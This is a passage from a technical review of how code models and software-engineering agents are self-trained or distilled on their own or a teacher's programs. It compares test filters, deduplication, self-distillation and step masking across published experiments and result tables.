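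For reasoning, some evidence favors longer responses. Wu and colleagues trained the same model separately on two sets of solutions to the same 200,000 problems, one written by a model that reasons at length and the other by a model that reasons briefly. After eight passes through the data, the model scored 60.3% with the long reasoning and 43.1% with the short. The two teachers may have differed in quality as well as length, but the gap is a reason not to assume that the shortest passing response is the best one to learn from. However, the model trained on long reasoning ran out of tokens before finishing an answer on about 22 benchmark problems, compared with 6.5 before training.

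### What published recipes use

The table shows how six recipes combine these filters. "Not stated" means that the description of the training method gives no such rule.

| Recipe | Test rule | Samples per problem | Cap | Duplicates | Length rule | Who wrote the samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues (2022), mathematics in Python | Correct answer | About 145 or 235 over all of training, depending on the dataset | Not stated | Removes matching syntax trees | Line limit based on the reference solution | The model itself, with reference solutions added |
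| RFT (Yuan and colleagues), school mathematics | Correct answer and calculations | 100 | Not stated | Keeps one per list of equations | Not stated | A fine-tuned copy of the model |
| ReST-EM (Singh and colleagues) | All tests | 64 | 10 | Not stated | Not stated | The model itself |
| *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, self-training experiment | The task's tests | 30 per round | 2 | Not stated | Prefers runs with fewer responses | The model itself |
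| *X-Coder* (Wu and colleagues) | Best score on tests written by models | 8 | 1 | Keeps one per problem | Drops incomplete responses | Stronger models |
| *From Patches to Trajectories*, comparison method | The task's tests | 4 | 1 | Keeps one per task | Keeps the shortest successful run | A teacher model |

The two recipes from 2026 use distillation, as do those in *SWE-smith* (2025) and *R2E-Gym* (2025). They all fine-tune smaller models on successful runs by stronger ones. Their filters would work equally well on a model's own samples, but the best settings may differ. For example, a strong teacher solves more of the hard problems, so a cap is less necessary to balance the data.

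### Format checks

The test filter runs only the program, but fine-tuning also teaches the model to write the text around it. A response might contain a correct program followed by an unfinished one. If the filter extracts and runs only the first program, the response passes, and the model learns to add unfinished code. A format check can require finished reasoning, a single program and nothing after it.

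Wu and colleagues keep a response only if its reasoning is complete and Python can parse the program. Every program that passes the tests can be parsed, so checking this first only avoids running the tests on programs that can't.

Format checks can also be too strict. *AuXSpec* (2026), which covers writing formal program specifications, avoids one such error in its evaluation by accepting code blocks regardless of how the model capitalizes the language's name. Format checks take little compute and remove obvious faults, but the case for them rests more on custom than on experiments that measure their effect.

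### Problems that the model always solves

Some reinforcement learning methods compare each sample's reward with the average for that problem. If every sample gets the same reward, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) starts with four programs per problem and draws up to four more if the first four all get the same reward.

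Fine-tuning on passing samples changes the model even on problems it always solves. The filter removes nothing from these problems, so the passing samples have the same distribution as the model's own output. The first training update is therefore zero on average, but training on any particular ten programs still makes the model more likely to produce them. Sampling at a low temperature also shifts the model towards its most common answers. Easy problems therefore take up training time and may make the model's programs less varied, without improving its pass rate.

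The case for removing problems that the latest model always solves is weaker after the first round of ReST-EM, because training restarts from the base model, which may still need examples from those problems.

It is also hard to tell from a few samples which problems are easy. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report on a model trained with reinforcement learning, rates the difficulty of its 8,600 coding problems by having a small Qwen model attempt each one eight times. If the small model has a 90% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 43% chance of solving it all eight times.

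The ratings also go out of date. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says its model reliably solved about 10% of its competitive programming problems at the start of reinforcement learning and about 70% at the end. The closest evidence for fine-tuning is NExT's finding that dropping tasks with a pass rate above 10% saved compute and improved the trained model. That filter also removed many moderately difficult tasks, so the result doesn't show the effect of removing only the tasks the model always solves.

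Wu and colleagues discarded about 36.9% of their generated tasks because GPT-5 never passed the tests, which suggested that the tasks were ambiguous or incomplete. A self-training loop drops unsolved problems automatically, unless a wrong program passes the tests.

### Duplicate problems and benchmark problems

A cap on solutions per problem works only if each problem appears once in the data. If the same contest problem appears under two titles, a cap of ten allows twenty solutions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes two ways to find such duplicates. One compares the problem statements with MinHash, a fast method of estimating how much two texts overlap, and the other uses AI agents to look up the problems' original identifiers.

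Removing benchmark problems keeps the evaluation valid, because a model that has trained on a problem may remember the solution. This risk remains in self-training, where the model writes its own solutions, because the tests still show which of them are right.

*AuXSpec* removes from its training data the 300 problems in its own test set and those it can trace to Verina, another benchmark. Of Verina's 189 problems, 43 link to a total of 36 problems on the programming site LeetCode. The filters removed 21 training samples that matched AuXSpec test problems and 166 that matched the LeetCode problems, and a recount found none left. The links cannot identify copies of the other 146 Verina problems. For tasks that edit existing projects, *R2E-Gym* uses a broader rule and leaves out every project that also appears in SWE-bench.

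Ni and colleagues found that many training and test questions in MathQA-Python, a set of mathematics problems with Python solutions, used the same template with different numbers. After self-training on the original version, a model with 125 million parameters solved 77.6% of the test questions at the first attempt. When they split the data so that no template appeared in both the training and test questions, the same kind of model solved 11.7%.

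The cleaned version also had fewer training problems, which could explain part of the drop. But OpenAI's Codex, which was given only four examples instead of being trained on the set, scored 6.0% on the original version and 5.0% on the cleaned one, so the cleaned questions were not much harder in themselves. A filter for exact copies only would have missed the overlap, because the overlapping questions used different numbers.

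## Training with and without the test filter

Papers on self-training usually report the gain over the same model before training. That gain combines the effect of fine-tuning on a random selection of the model's own programs with the added effect of using tests to select them. If a model scores 40% before training, 44% after training on random samples, and 50% after training on passing ones, the tests account for six of the ten points.

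In theory, training on unfiltered samples should have almost no effect, as with problems that the model always solves, where the filter removes nothing. But this holds only if the samples are drawn at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary and the prompt is the same in sampling and training. Most developers change at least one of these, and training then moves the model towards the altered distribution, whether or not the programs work.

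### Simple self-distillation

In the Apple study *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained models on programs the models had written, without running any of the programs. They used the following procedure for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model.

1. The model writes one response to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, at temperature 1.6. At each step it considers only the 20 most probable tokens, and among those only the smallest leading group whose probabilities add up to at least 80%.
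2. A simple check removes empty responses and one-line stubs. No test, reference solution or second model judges the rest.
3. The model trains on what remains.
4. The trained model answers new problems at temperature 0.9.

The main evaluation used LiveCodeBench v6, which has 131 contest problems from February to May 2025. All six models improved.

| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@5 before | Pass@5 after |
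|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | 76.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% | 74.4% | 86.1% | 88.0% |

The gains on the 131 problems range from 2.1 points, or fewer than three problems, to 12.9 points, or about 17 problems. Zhang and colleagues also explored training and decoding settings on these same problems, which may slightly favor the trained models. Qwen3-30B-Instruct also gained 8.5 points on 374 earlier problems, so the effect is unlikely to be a quirk of one benchmark.

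Results outside contest programming are mixed. Qwen3-30B-Instruct barely changed on HumanEval's Python problems, where it already scored 95%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on a version of HumanEval that tests shell commands. The Llama model fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on a mathematics competition because it often wrote a block of code instead of a final number. Unfiltered training had changed the form of its answers, and a similar change could raise scores on a benchmark that requires code.

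### Why unchecked programs might help

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right. After `if n ==`, for example, the context usually determines the value. At a "fork", several tokens could lead to a working program. At the start of a function body, for example, the model could begin with a loop, a recursive call or a new data structure. No single temperature suits both, because a temperature low enough to avoid errors at locks also reduces variety at forks. The earlier program that needed one unlikely token and 100 routine ones posed the same problem.

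Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 99%, and ten wrong tokens share the remaining 1%. Under the sampling settings above, only the right token survives the cut-off, so training pushes its probability towards 100%. At a fork, suppose four useful tokens have probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20% and 10%, and fifty useless ones share the last 5%. Only the four useful tokens survive, and training pushes their probabilities towards 36%, 26%, 23% and 15%. Training on these samples therefore removes the errors at the lock and evens out the choices at the fork without any information about which programs work.

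In a small simulation with one fork and three locks, training raised the highest success rate at any temperature from 8.3% to 13.8%. The temperature that achieved it rose from 0.64 to 2.09, because the locks had become safe enough to allow more variety at the fork.

A cut-off during decoding also removes unlikely tokens, so better decoding settings might have produced the same gain without training. Zhang and colleagues tested this by trying many temperatures on the untrained models. The untrained Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5%, and the trained version scored 11.8 points above the best of these results. The lead was 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 1.1 points for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

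This control leaves open whether a two-step decoder, which applies the training settings first and the evaluation settings second, could match the trained model without any training. The original model with this decoder would behave exactly like a model that fitted its training samples perfectly, as the trained model in the simulation does. The search on the real models varied the temperature of an ordinary one-step decoder. Zhang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that choosing the surviving tokens first would only shift the compromise between locks and forks, but a perfectly trained model would have the same limitation. If real training beats the two-step decoder, the extra gain must come from how the model generalizes from its 10,000 examples, which the account of locks and forks does not explain.

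### Training on mostly unusable output

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 2.0 and removed the cut-off. About 62% of the responses then contained no extractable code, and many others began sensibly but became an incoherent mix of languages. Training Qwen3-30B-Instruct on all of these responses still raised its pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1% and its pass@5 from 53.5% to 64.0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that correct programs may not be the main source of the gains.

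The experiment shows that a training set can help even when most of it is useless as code. It is weaker evidence that correctness doesn't matter, because about 37% of the responses, or roughly 3,800, contained code, and some of those programs may have been correct. The 48.1% score also came from the best of 100 combinations of saved model and decoding temperature, all scored on the benchmark itself, and 38 of them did not beat the untrained model's 42.4%.

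The explanation based on token probabilities also has trouble with this result. If the training samples are drawn at temperature 2.0 without a cut-off, a model that fits them perfectly and is decoded at 0.9 is equivalent to the original model decoded at 1.8 with the same evaluation cut-off, so training should add nothing that a higher temperature couldn't provide. Either fine-tuning changed something else, such as how the model lays out its reasoning before the code, or the model learned only a useful part of the sampled distribution.

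The score is 7.2 points below the 55.3% from the usual settings. The two runs differ in both the cut-off and how many of the sampled programs work, so the gap cannot be attributed to either one alone. Zhang and colleagues do not report a run trained only on passing samples, which would have shown how much a test filter adds to the 55.3% score.

### Asking the model for different programs

Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, also trained a model on its own unchecked programs, but changed the prompt instead of relying on temperature. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote five programs per problem in sequence. Each prompt after the first included the earlier programs and an instruction to write a different one. Before fine-tuning, Fithian and colleagues removed the earlier programs from the prompts, much as STaR removes its hint, so that the model would learn to write varied programs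 unprompted.

Their control trained the same model on five programs per problem that it had written independently. The control used the same number of examples, between 820 and 5,000 depending on the benchmark, and also had no filter. The table gives the change in pass@100 on HumanEval and MBPP, both with the extra EvalPlus tests, and on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems.

| Benchmark | Independent programs | Programs written in sequence |
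|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | +0.7 points | +10.8 points |
| MBPP | +1.8 points | +12.5 points |
| DS-1000 | −3.4 points | +12.4 points |

The small changes in the control are close to what the theory predicts for unfiltered samples. The large gains show that a different way of sampling can widen the range of problems a model solves, without any test. But pass@1 fell by about two points on HumanEval and MBPP and by 6.4 points on DS-1000, so the method helps only when users can draw several programs and check them.

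In the main runs, Fithian and colleagues trained and evaluated on the same problems, but the gain persisted when they trained on half of each benchmark and tested on the other half. They also compared sequential training with and without a correctness filter, and found relatively small differences in coverage. This result is expected if the gain comes from variety, but it is weak evidence about pass@1, where removing wrong programs should matter most.

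### When filtering lowers the score

The best-known evidence against the test filter comes from distillation. *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected solutions to contest problems by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The team had tests for the problems from CodeContests, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three selections of R1's solutions.

| R1 solutions used | Examples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
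|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.59% |
| Correct only | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.34% |
| Incorrect only | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.53% |

The full set is almost three times as large as the other two, so its lead could come from size alone, but size cannot explain why training on incorrect solutions beat training on correct ones by 5.3 points on LiveCodeBench. On CodeContests the difference is only 0.2 points, which is too small to mean much.

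Ahmad and colleagues found that the incorrect solutions were for harder problems, and suggest that a student can learn from a strong teacher's failed attempts at them. Sorting solutions by whether they pass can greatly change the mix of problems. With the earlier pass rates of 80% on an easy problem and 5% on a hard one, and equally many attempts at each, the hard problem supplies 6% of the passing solutions and 83% of the failing ones, so comparing correct with incorrect solutions mostly means comparing easy problems with hard ones.

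Some of the "incorrect" solutions were probably right, because CodeContests tests are known to reject some correct programs. R1's failed solutions can also contain long stretches of sound reasoning that a weaker student could not have produced. A model that trains on its own failures has no stronger teacher to learn from. The result is a good reason to watch which problems a filter removes, but it isn't evidence that wrong programs are better training data than right ones.

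*Seed-Coder* (2025), which describes a family of code models, reports the same loss of hard problems with a different filter. A model scored each response for correctness, and the filter discarded many challenging examples because they had higher error rates. To recover more of them, a model wrote solutions together with unit tests and revised any solution that failed until it passed or reached a limit on attempts. This method still requires programs to pass and uses more computing on the problems where few do, but it relies on tests that the model itself wrote.

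### Filters that never run the program

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of filters in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, part of the OpenThoughts project, which builds open training sets. This too is distillation. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 63,200 answers to coding questions, and for each filter the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the answers that remained. The scores are averages over three programming benchmarks, with standard errors between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

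| Filter | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps answers with a block marked as Python | 31,600 | 27.8% |
| None | 63,200 | 27.4% |
| Keeps answers that a text classifier rates as similar to R1's contest solutions | 31,600 | 27.2% |
| Keeps the longest half of the answers to each question | 31,600 | 26.9% |
| Keeps the largest group of equivalent programs, as judged by GPT-4o-mini | 31,600 | 26.6% |
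| Keeps the shortest half of the answers to each question | 31,600 | 26.5% |
| Removes answers not entirely in English | 31,600 | 26.2% |
| Keeps answers that GPT-4o-mini judges correct | 31,600 | 25.5% |
| Random | 31,600 | 25.1% |
| Removes answers with very long paragraphs | 31,600 | 19.6% |

Guha and colleagues decided not to filter answers, since no filter clearly beat training on all of them. That is sensible if the answers have already been generated. But the unfiltered set is twice as large as the filtered ones, so the fair way to judge a filter is to compare it with the random selection. Checking for a Python block scored 2.7 points higher than the random selection, which made up for losing half the data.

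Filtering programs by asking GPT-4o-mini whether they were correct gained only 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. This might mean that correctness matters little, or that GPT-4o-mini was a poor judge of programs by a stronger model. None of the filters ran tests, so the experiment does not show which explanation is right. It does provide some evidence for format checks, which otherwise lack experimental support.

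### Game projects and a check that nearly everything passes

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, provide the clearest evidence in favor of filtering a model's own output. In their first set of experiments, a model receives a one-paragraph description of a game and writes a complete project for Godot, an open-source game engine. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 111 reference projects, then had it write eight projects for each of the 111 descriptions, 888 in all.

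The strict check starts each project without a display and requires the engine to report no errors. Only 73 of the 888 projects passed. The lenient check just opens the project and quits, and 887 passed, so it filters out almost nothing. Neither check tests whether the game plays as described.

Zhou and colleagues then trained fresh copies of the base model, each on the 111 reference projects plus 67 more, and varied only the source of the 67. They tested the trained models on 25 descriptions of games of kinds that the models had not trained on.

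| Additional 67 projects | Projects that start without errors |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| The model's own, strict check | 13.6% |
| The model's own, lenient check | 8.6% |
| Copies of reference projects | 5.6% |

Of the 67 projects that passed the lenient check, 54 failed the strict one, and adding those 54 to the training data did not improve the model. The gain from training on projects that passed the strict check therefore did not come from more data or from the model's own style of output. Training the model to copy reference projects made it worse, so extra training on the same descriptions did not cause the gain either.

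The outcome measured here is the same property that the filter selects for. Every project that failed the strict check contained a parse error, so the model mainly learned to write valid code, as the Julia and Ballerina models did after fine-tuning. A separate AI judge, which played no part in training, also found that the number of projects that both started and matched their description rose from 5.0 to 7.4 per hundred after this round. Later rounds raised the strict-check rate further, but there was no lenient counterpart at the same stage to compare them with.

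### Fixing the problems and the number of examples

Zhou and colleagues used the introductory problems in APPS for a comparison with real unit tests. They briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 300 solutions, and the resulting model solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems. It then wrote eight programs for each of 1,500 training problems. For 527 of the problems, at least one program passed every test. They built three training sets of 1,300 programs and trained the model on each, with eight random seeds.

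Training on programs that passed every test raised pass@1 by 5.15 points. Training on programs that passed at least half the tests, but not all, raised it by 2.11 points. Training on programs that Python could parse but that failed at least one test left pass@1 almost unchanged (−0.10 points) and lowered pass@8 by 3.16 points.

These three sets cover different problems, so comparing them has the same weakness as the OpenCodeReasoning comparison. On the 173 problems that all three could cover, training on fully passing programs still scored 3.3 points higher than training on partly passing ones. The difference in problems therefore doesn't explain the result.

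Zhou and colleagues removed this weakness in a second experiment. They started from a new set of 1,300 passing programs and replaced some of them with failing programs for the same problems, keeping the reference solutions and the total number of programs fixed. They trained the model with 23 random seeds at each proportion of failing programs.

| Share of programs that pass | Gain in pass@1 | Gain if proportional to the share |
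|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 points | 7.39 points |
| 87.5% | 6.32 points | 6.46 points |
| 75% | 5.37 points | 5.54 points |
| 50% | 3.59 points | 3.69 points |
| 25% | 1.89 points | 1.85 points |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to the share of passing programs. Failing programs seem to take the place of passing ones but otherwise have little effect on pass@1. If the training samples passed at the same 20% rate as the model's answers to held-out problems, a random selection would gain about 1.5 points, assuming the same proportionality. Filtering by tests would then account for about four-fifths of the 7.39-point gain. This is an extrapolation, because 20% is below the lowest share tested and a random selection would include problems that the model never solved.

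The tests had caught the failing programs in this experiment. A real false positive is usually closer to being right, like the earlier program that starts its variables at zero. The gain of 2.11 points from partly passing programs suggests that training on near misses still helps. False positives may therefore do less harm than the table suggests.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the two kinds of test error. Replacing a quarter of the passing programs with failing ones lowered the score by 1.58 points. Hiding three-quarters of the passing programs for every problem, while keeping the number of training examples the same, lowered it by only 0.03 points. One correct program was about as useful as another, so strict tests that reject many correct programs do little harm if enough correct ones remain. They do more harm on hard problems, where they might reject all of the few correct programs.

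This result applies to fine-tuning, which leaves rejected programs out of the training data, whereas online reinforcement learning penalizes the model for them. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each program's reward with the average for its problem. The model was less accurate on its training problems when correct programs were rejected than when wrong ones were accepted. The difference on new problems was too uncertain to interpret.

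The strict filter with eight programs per problem beat the weak filter with 32, so drawing more samples did not make up for a weak filter. With the size of the training set fixed, going from eight programs to 32 added another 1.62 points under the strict filter. Under the weak filter, which accepts partly passing programs, it added 0.31 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Why the answers differ

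The two main studies of self-training seem to contradict each other because they compare different things. Zhang and colleagues found gains of up to 12.9 points from training with no filter, while Zhou and colleagues found no gain from training on failing programs.

| Study | Who wrote the samples | What it compares | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The model itself | Unfiltered training with no training | Sampling settings, answer format, correct programs among the samples |
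| Fithian and colleagues | The model itself | Two ways of sampling, both unfiltered | The main gains are in pass@100, not pass@1 |
| Ahmad and colleagues | A stronger model | Correct, incorrect and all solutions | Harder problems among the failures, size of the full set |
| Guha and colleagues | A stronger model | Filters that run no tests | Unreliable judgments of correctness |
| Zhou and colleagues, games | The model itself | A strict and a lenient check | The score measures the same property as the check |
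| Zhou and colleagues, APPS | The model itself | Different shares of passing programs | One small model, one source of problems |

An unfiltered set also contains correct programs. If Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved its training problems about as often as it solved LiveCodeBench problems, about 40% of its unfiltered samples were correct. The set of failing programs in the APPS experiment, by contrast, excluded every program that passed the tests.

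The starting models also differ. Qwen3-30B-Instruct had already been trained extensively to follow instructions, which may have left it with token probabilities that were easy to improve. The APPS model was fine-tuned on only 300 solutions in preparation, and probably had more to learn about writing correct programs. A test filter and a better token distribution could each add several points, with the amount from each depending on the model.

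### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these published comparisons varies both the filter and the sampling settings on the same model. An experiment could use the model and the 10,000 problems from simple self-distillation and sample, say, 32 programs per problem under two settings: temperature 1 with no cut-off, and temperature 1.6 with the cut-off. For each setting, the researchers would build three training sets from the problems with several passing and several failing programs, with only passing programs in one set, only failing programs in another, and a random selection in the third.

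Each set would need the same number of programs for each problem. The programs should have similar lengths, and each response should end in one complete block of code that Python can parse. Otherwise the passing set would differ from the others in format as well as correctness. Every model, including the untrained one, would need its own best decoding settings, chosen on separate problems. The untrained model should also have the two-step decoder as an option.

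| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Passing with random programs, same sampling settings | What the tests add |
| Random programs with no training, temperature 1 | Effects of format and of fine-tuning itself |
| Random programs at temperature 1.6 with random programs at temperature 1 | What the altered token distribution adds |
| Failing programs with no training | Whether wrong programs can help at all |

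Two further runs could add failed attempts at problems the model never solved, to test whether hard problems help a model without a teacher, as they do in distillation. The evaluation would need far more than 131 problems, and several training seeds for each set, because the effects may be only one or two points. If training on passing programs beat training on random ones by the same margin at both temperatures, the two gains would add up, and developers could use both. If the margin shrank at the higher temperature, part of the gain that appears to come from the test filter would be available without any tests.

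## Self-training of agents that edit whole repositories

Much programming work consists of changing a project that already has hundreds of files. A language model does this as an agent. It writes a command, a program called the scaffold runs the command and returns the output, and the model uses the output to choose its next step. The run ends when the agent submits a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove. Self-training treats the whole run as one sample. If the final patch passes the project's tests, every step of the run goes into the training set.

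### One verdict for dozens of steps

Suppose users report that a date parser crashes on 29 February. The agent opens the wrong file, then sends an edit command without a line number and gets an error. After finding the parser, it changes the leap-year rule incorrectly, writes a short script that still crashes, corrects the rule and submits a patch that passes the tests. The fine-tuning loss covers everything the agent wrote but not the tool output it read, so the training targets include the command that opened the wrong file, the malformed edit command and the incorrect edit.

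Training an agent on its own passing runs doesn't necessarily make the mistakes in those runs more common. Suppose an agent opens an irrelevant file in 30% of its runs, and passes 15% of those runs and 25% of the others. Its overall pass rate is then 22%, and about 20% of its passing runs include an irrelevant file. If training fit the passing runs perfectly, the agent would open an irrelevant file in about 20% of its runs instead of 30%. A wasteful step that doesn't affect success would stay as common as before. Training on a teacher's runs lacks even this weak protection, because the student can pick up mistakes it did not make before.

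### A 72-billion-parameter model trained on its own runs

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct without a teacher model. They kept 7,249 of 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 Python projects. They dropped tasks whose tests required the agent to guess a name, tasks with very large changes, and tasks that a language model had rated as unclear or badly tested. They also ran each task's tests 50 times and dropped the task if the results varied.

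Their first phase was one round of the self-training loop.

1. The model made ten runs at each task, or about 72,000 in total. It could use shell commands, search tools, a command that replaces a range of lines, and a submit command.
2. The test filter kept 6,548 runs, about 9% of the total.
3. The model trained on these runs for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data. The loss skipped any step that had caused a formatting error, which is known as masking the step. The step and its error message stayed in the text that the model read, so it could learn to recover from a malformed command without learning to write one.

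The reported settings, 50 updates with a batch size of 64, account for only 3,200 runs unless each batch held more than 64 runs.

A second phase used reinforcement learning. The table gives the scores on SWE-bench Verified and on two sets of newer tasks. Judging by the scores, each of the newer sets has about 40 tasks.

| Model | Verified, pass@1 | Verified, pass@10 | May tasks, pass@1 | June tasks, pass@1 |
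|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After self-training | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

### How much of the gain is command format

Golubev and colleagues attribute the untrained model's low score mainly to poor instruction following, which led to badly formatted commands. Their comparison with other agents supports this. In a different scaffold, the same untrained model scored 25.4% on SWE-bench Verified, 14 points higher than in theirs and about 5 points higher than after self-training. The other scaffold may have helped in other ways too, so formatting may not explain the whole 14-point difference. But the untrained model could clearly fix many more of these bugs than the 11.4% it fixed in their scaffold.

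Better command formatting could in principle explain the whole gain from self-training. If malformed commands ruined half of the model's runs at random before training and a tenth of them afterwards, pass@1 would rise from 11.4% to 20.5% with no improvement in debugging. Pass@10 would also rise. For example, if the model fixes a bug in 10% of its intact runs, the chance of at least one fix in ten runs would rise from 40% to 61%. The 12-point rise in pass@10 is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to fix new kinds of bugs.

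Training the same model on the well-formatted steps of its failed runs would help separate the two effects. A model that already handles its tools well should gain less from a first round of self-training than this one did.

### What reinforcement learning added

The second phase used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. In each iteration, the current model attempted 300 tasks, or 100 in the second stage, ten times each. An attempt earned 1 point if its patch passed and 0 if it failed, minus a penalty if it took too many steps. DAPO ignores tasks on which all ten attempts scored the same.

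Reinforcement learning accounts for 18.5 points of the 27.6-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, and self-training for the other 9.1. The comparison is uneven because reinforcement learning started from the self-trained model and used over 100 iterations, and therefore more than 100,000 additional runs, all from a recent version of the model. The 3.3-point gain in the last stage may come partly from evaluation with twice as much context, and that stage shows no clear gain on the May and June tasks.

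Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with individual steps, since it applies one score to every token in a run. But it does learn from failures. Golubev and colleagues warn against discarding runs that exceed the length limit, because in many of them the agent is repeating itself. Without those runs, training doesn't penalize the repetition, which can then become more frequent. Fine-tuning only on passing runs always discards these examples.

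Reinforcement learning was also more sensitive to sampling settings. Midway through training, a software update turned on a cut-off that excluded unlikely tokens. Scores improved at first but fell after 5 to 10 iterations, because DAPO's calculations assume that runs are sampled from the model's unaltered token probabilities. Scores recovered once the team removed the cut-off. ReST-EM and simple self-distillation use such cut-offs deliberately.

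### Self-training after learning from a teacher

An earlier experiment, described in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, was less successful. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 491 passing runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet first raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. The model then attempted each SWE-Gym task six times to generate its own training data, but the paper reports that "self-improvement remains ineffective" in this set-up.

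The order of training may explain the difference. The 72-billion-parameter model had not yet learned to use its tools and could learn this from its own successful runs, whereas the SWE-Gym model had already learned it from the teachers' runs. This explanation is only plausible, because the two studies also differ in model size, tasks and number of samples.

SWE-Gym also tested self-training in MoatlessTools, a scaffold that leads the model through fixed stages instead of letting it plan the whole run. The best model there reached 19.7% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier tasks, compared with 15.3% for the teacher-trained model in the other scaffold. The 19.7% is a final score that includes whatever the fixed stages contributed, so it doesn't measure the gain from self-training.

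More recent work also suggests modest gains without a teacher. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started from 101 issues and used self-play to generate new repair tasks for the model to practise on. A teacher supplied verified repairs for tasks that the model failed on every attempt, and reinforcement learning also trained the model on tasks that it sometimes solved. The scores of the version without a teacher can be calculated from the reported differences.

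| Benchmark | Before training | Self-play without a teacher | Self-play guided by a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 27.7% | 29.1% | 31.7% |
| TerminalBench 2.1 | 11.0% | 13.1% | 17.2% |

The student, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, gained 1.4 and 2.1 points without a teacher and 4.0 and 6.2 points with one. A teacher can cover what the student's own samples miss. However, many SWE-bench Pro tasks have flawed tests or descriptions, so a difference of one or two points on that benchmark should be interpreted with caution.

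*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) condenses an agent's past runs, including the failures, into short descriptions of recurring mistakes and successful repairs, which then inform further training. The method reached 50.4% on SWE-bench Verified after three iterations and did better than other self-improvement methods with the same compute.

### When a stronger model supplies the runs

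*SWE-smith* created about 50,000 tasks by introducing bugs into 128 working projects and keeping the bugs that made at least one test fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks and passed 36% of the time, compared with 9% for the 72-billion-parameter model on its own training tasks. The task sets differ, but the contrast shows how many more examples a strong teacher can provide.

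The researchers kept at most three passing runs per task because they found that repeated successes on easy tasks made the trained model worse. Training on the remaining 5,016 runs raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 33.4 points to 40.2%, slightly above the 39.0% that the larger model reached with both self-training and reinforcement learning.

The student got stuck repeating commands more often than the teacher it learned from. In more than a quarter of its runs, it repeated the same command at least ten times in a row, often one that displays part of a file, compared with under 4% of the teacher's runs. Runs with such a sequence failed 89% of the time. Because the teacher rarely gets stuck, its passing runs offer few examples of how to get out of one.

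Another experiment in *SWE-smith* shows that passing runs can teach different working habits. The researchers gave the teacher either an ordinary bug description or one that included a test the bug had broken. When given the test, the teacher solved more tasks but skipped writing a script to reproduce the bug. A student trained on those runs tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 of 500 benchmark tasks, compared with 379 for a student trained on runs from ordinary descriptions. The students' scores were close, at 7.3% and 7.7%. A test filter would accept both kinds of run because it checks only the patch.

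### Keeping the useful steps of failed runs

A failed run can contain many good steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) tried to use them by masking only the harmful steps. The team took 5,000 passing and 5,000 failed runs from the data published with SWE-smith, so this is distillation. Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a critic and labelled each step as good, unnecessary or harmful, without knowing whether the run had passed. The student was again a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

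| Training data | SWE-bench Verified | Pass@7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | not given |
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| 5,000 failed runs, harmful steps masked | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| 5,000 passing runs | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| All 10,000 runs | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| All 10,000 runs, harmful steps masked in the failed ones | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| All 10,000 runs, harmful steps masked in all of them | 29.4% | 41.2% |

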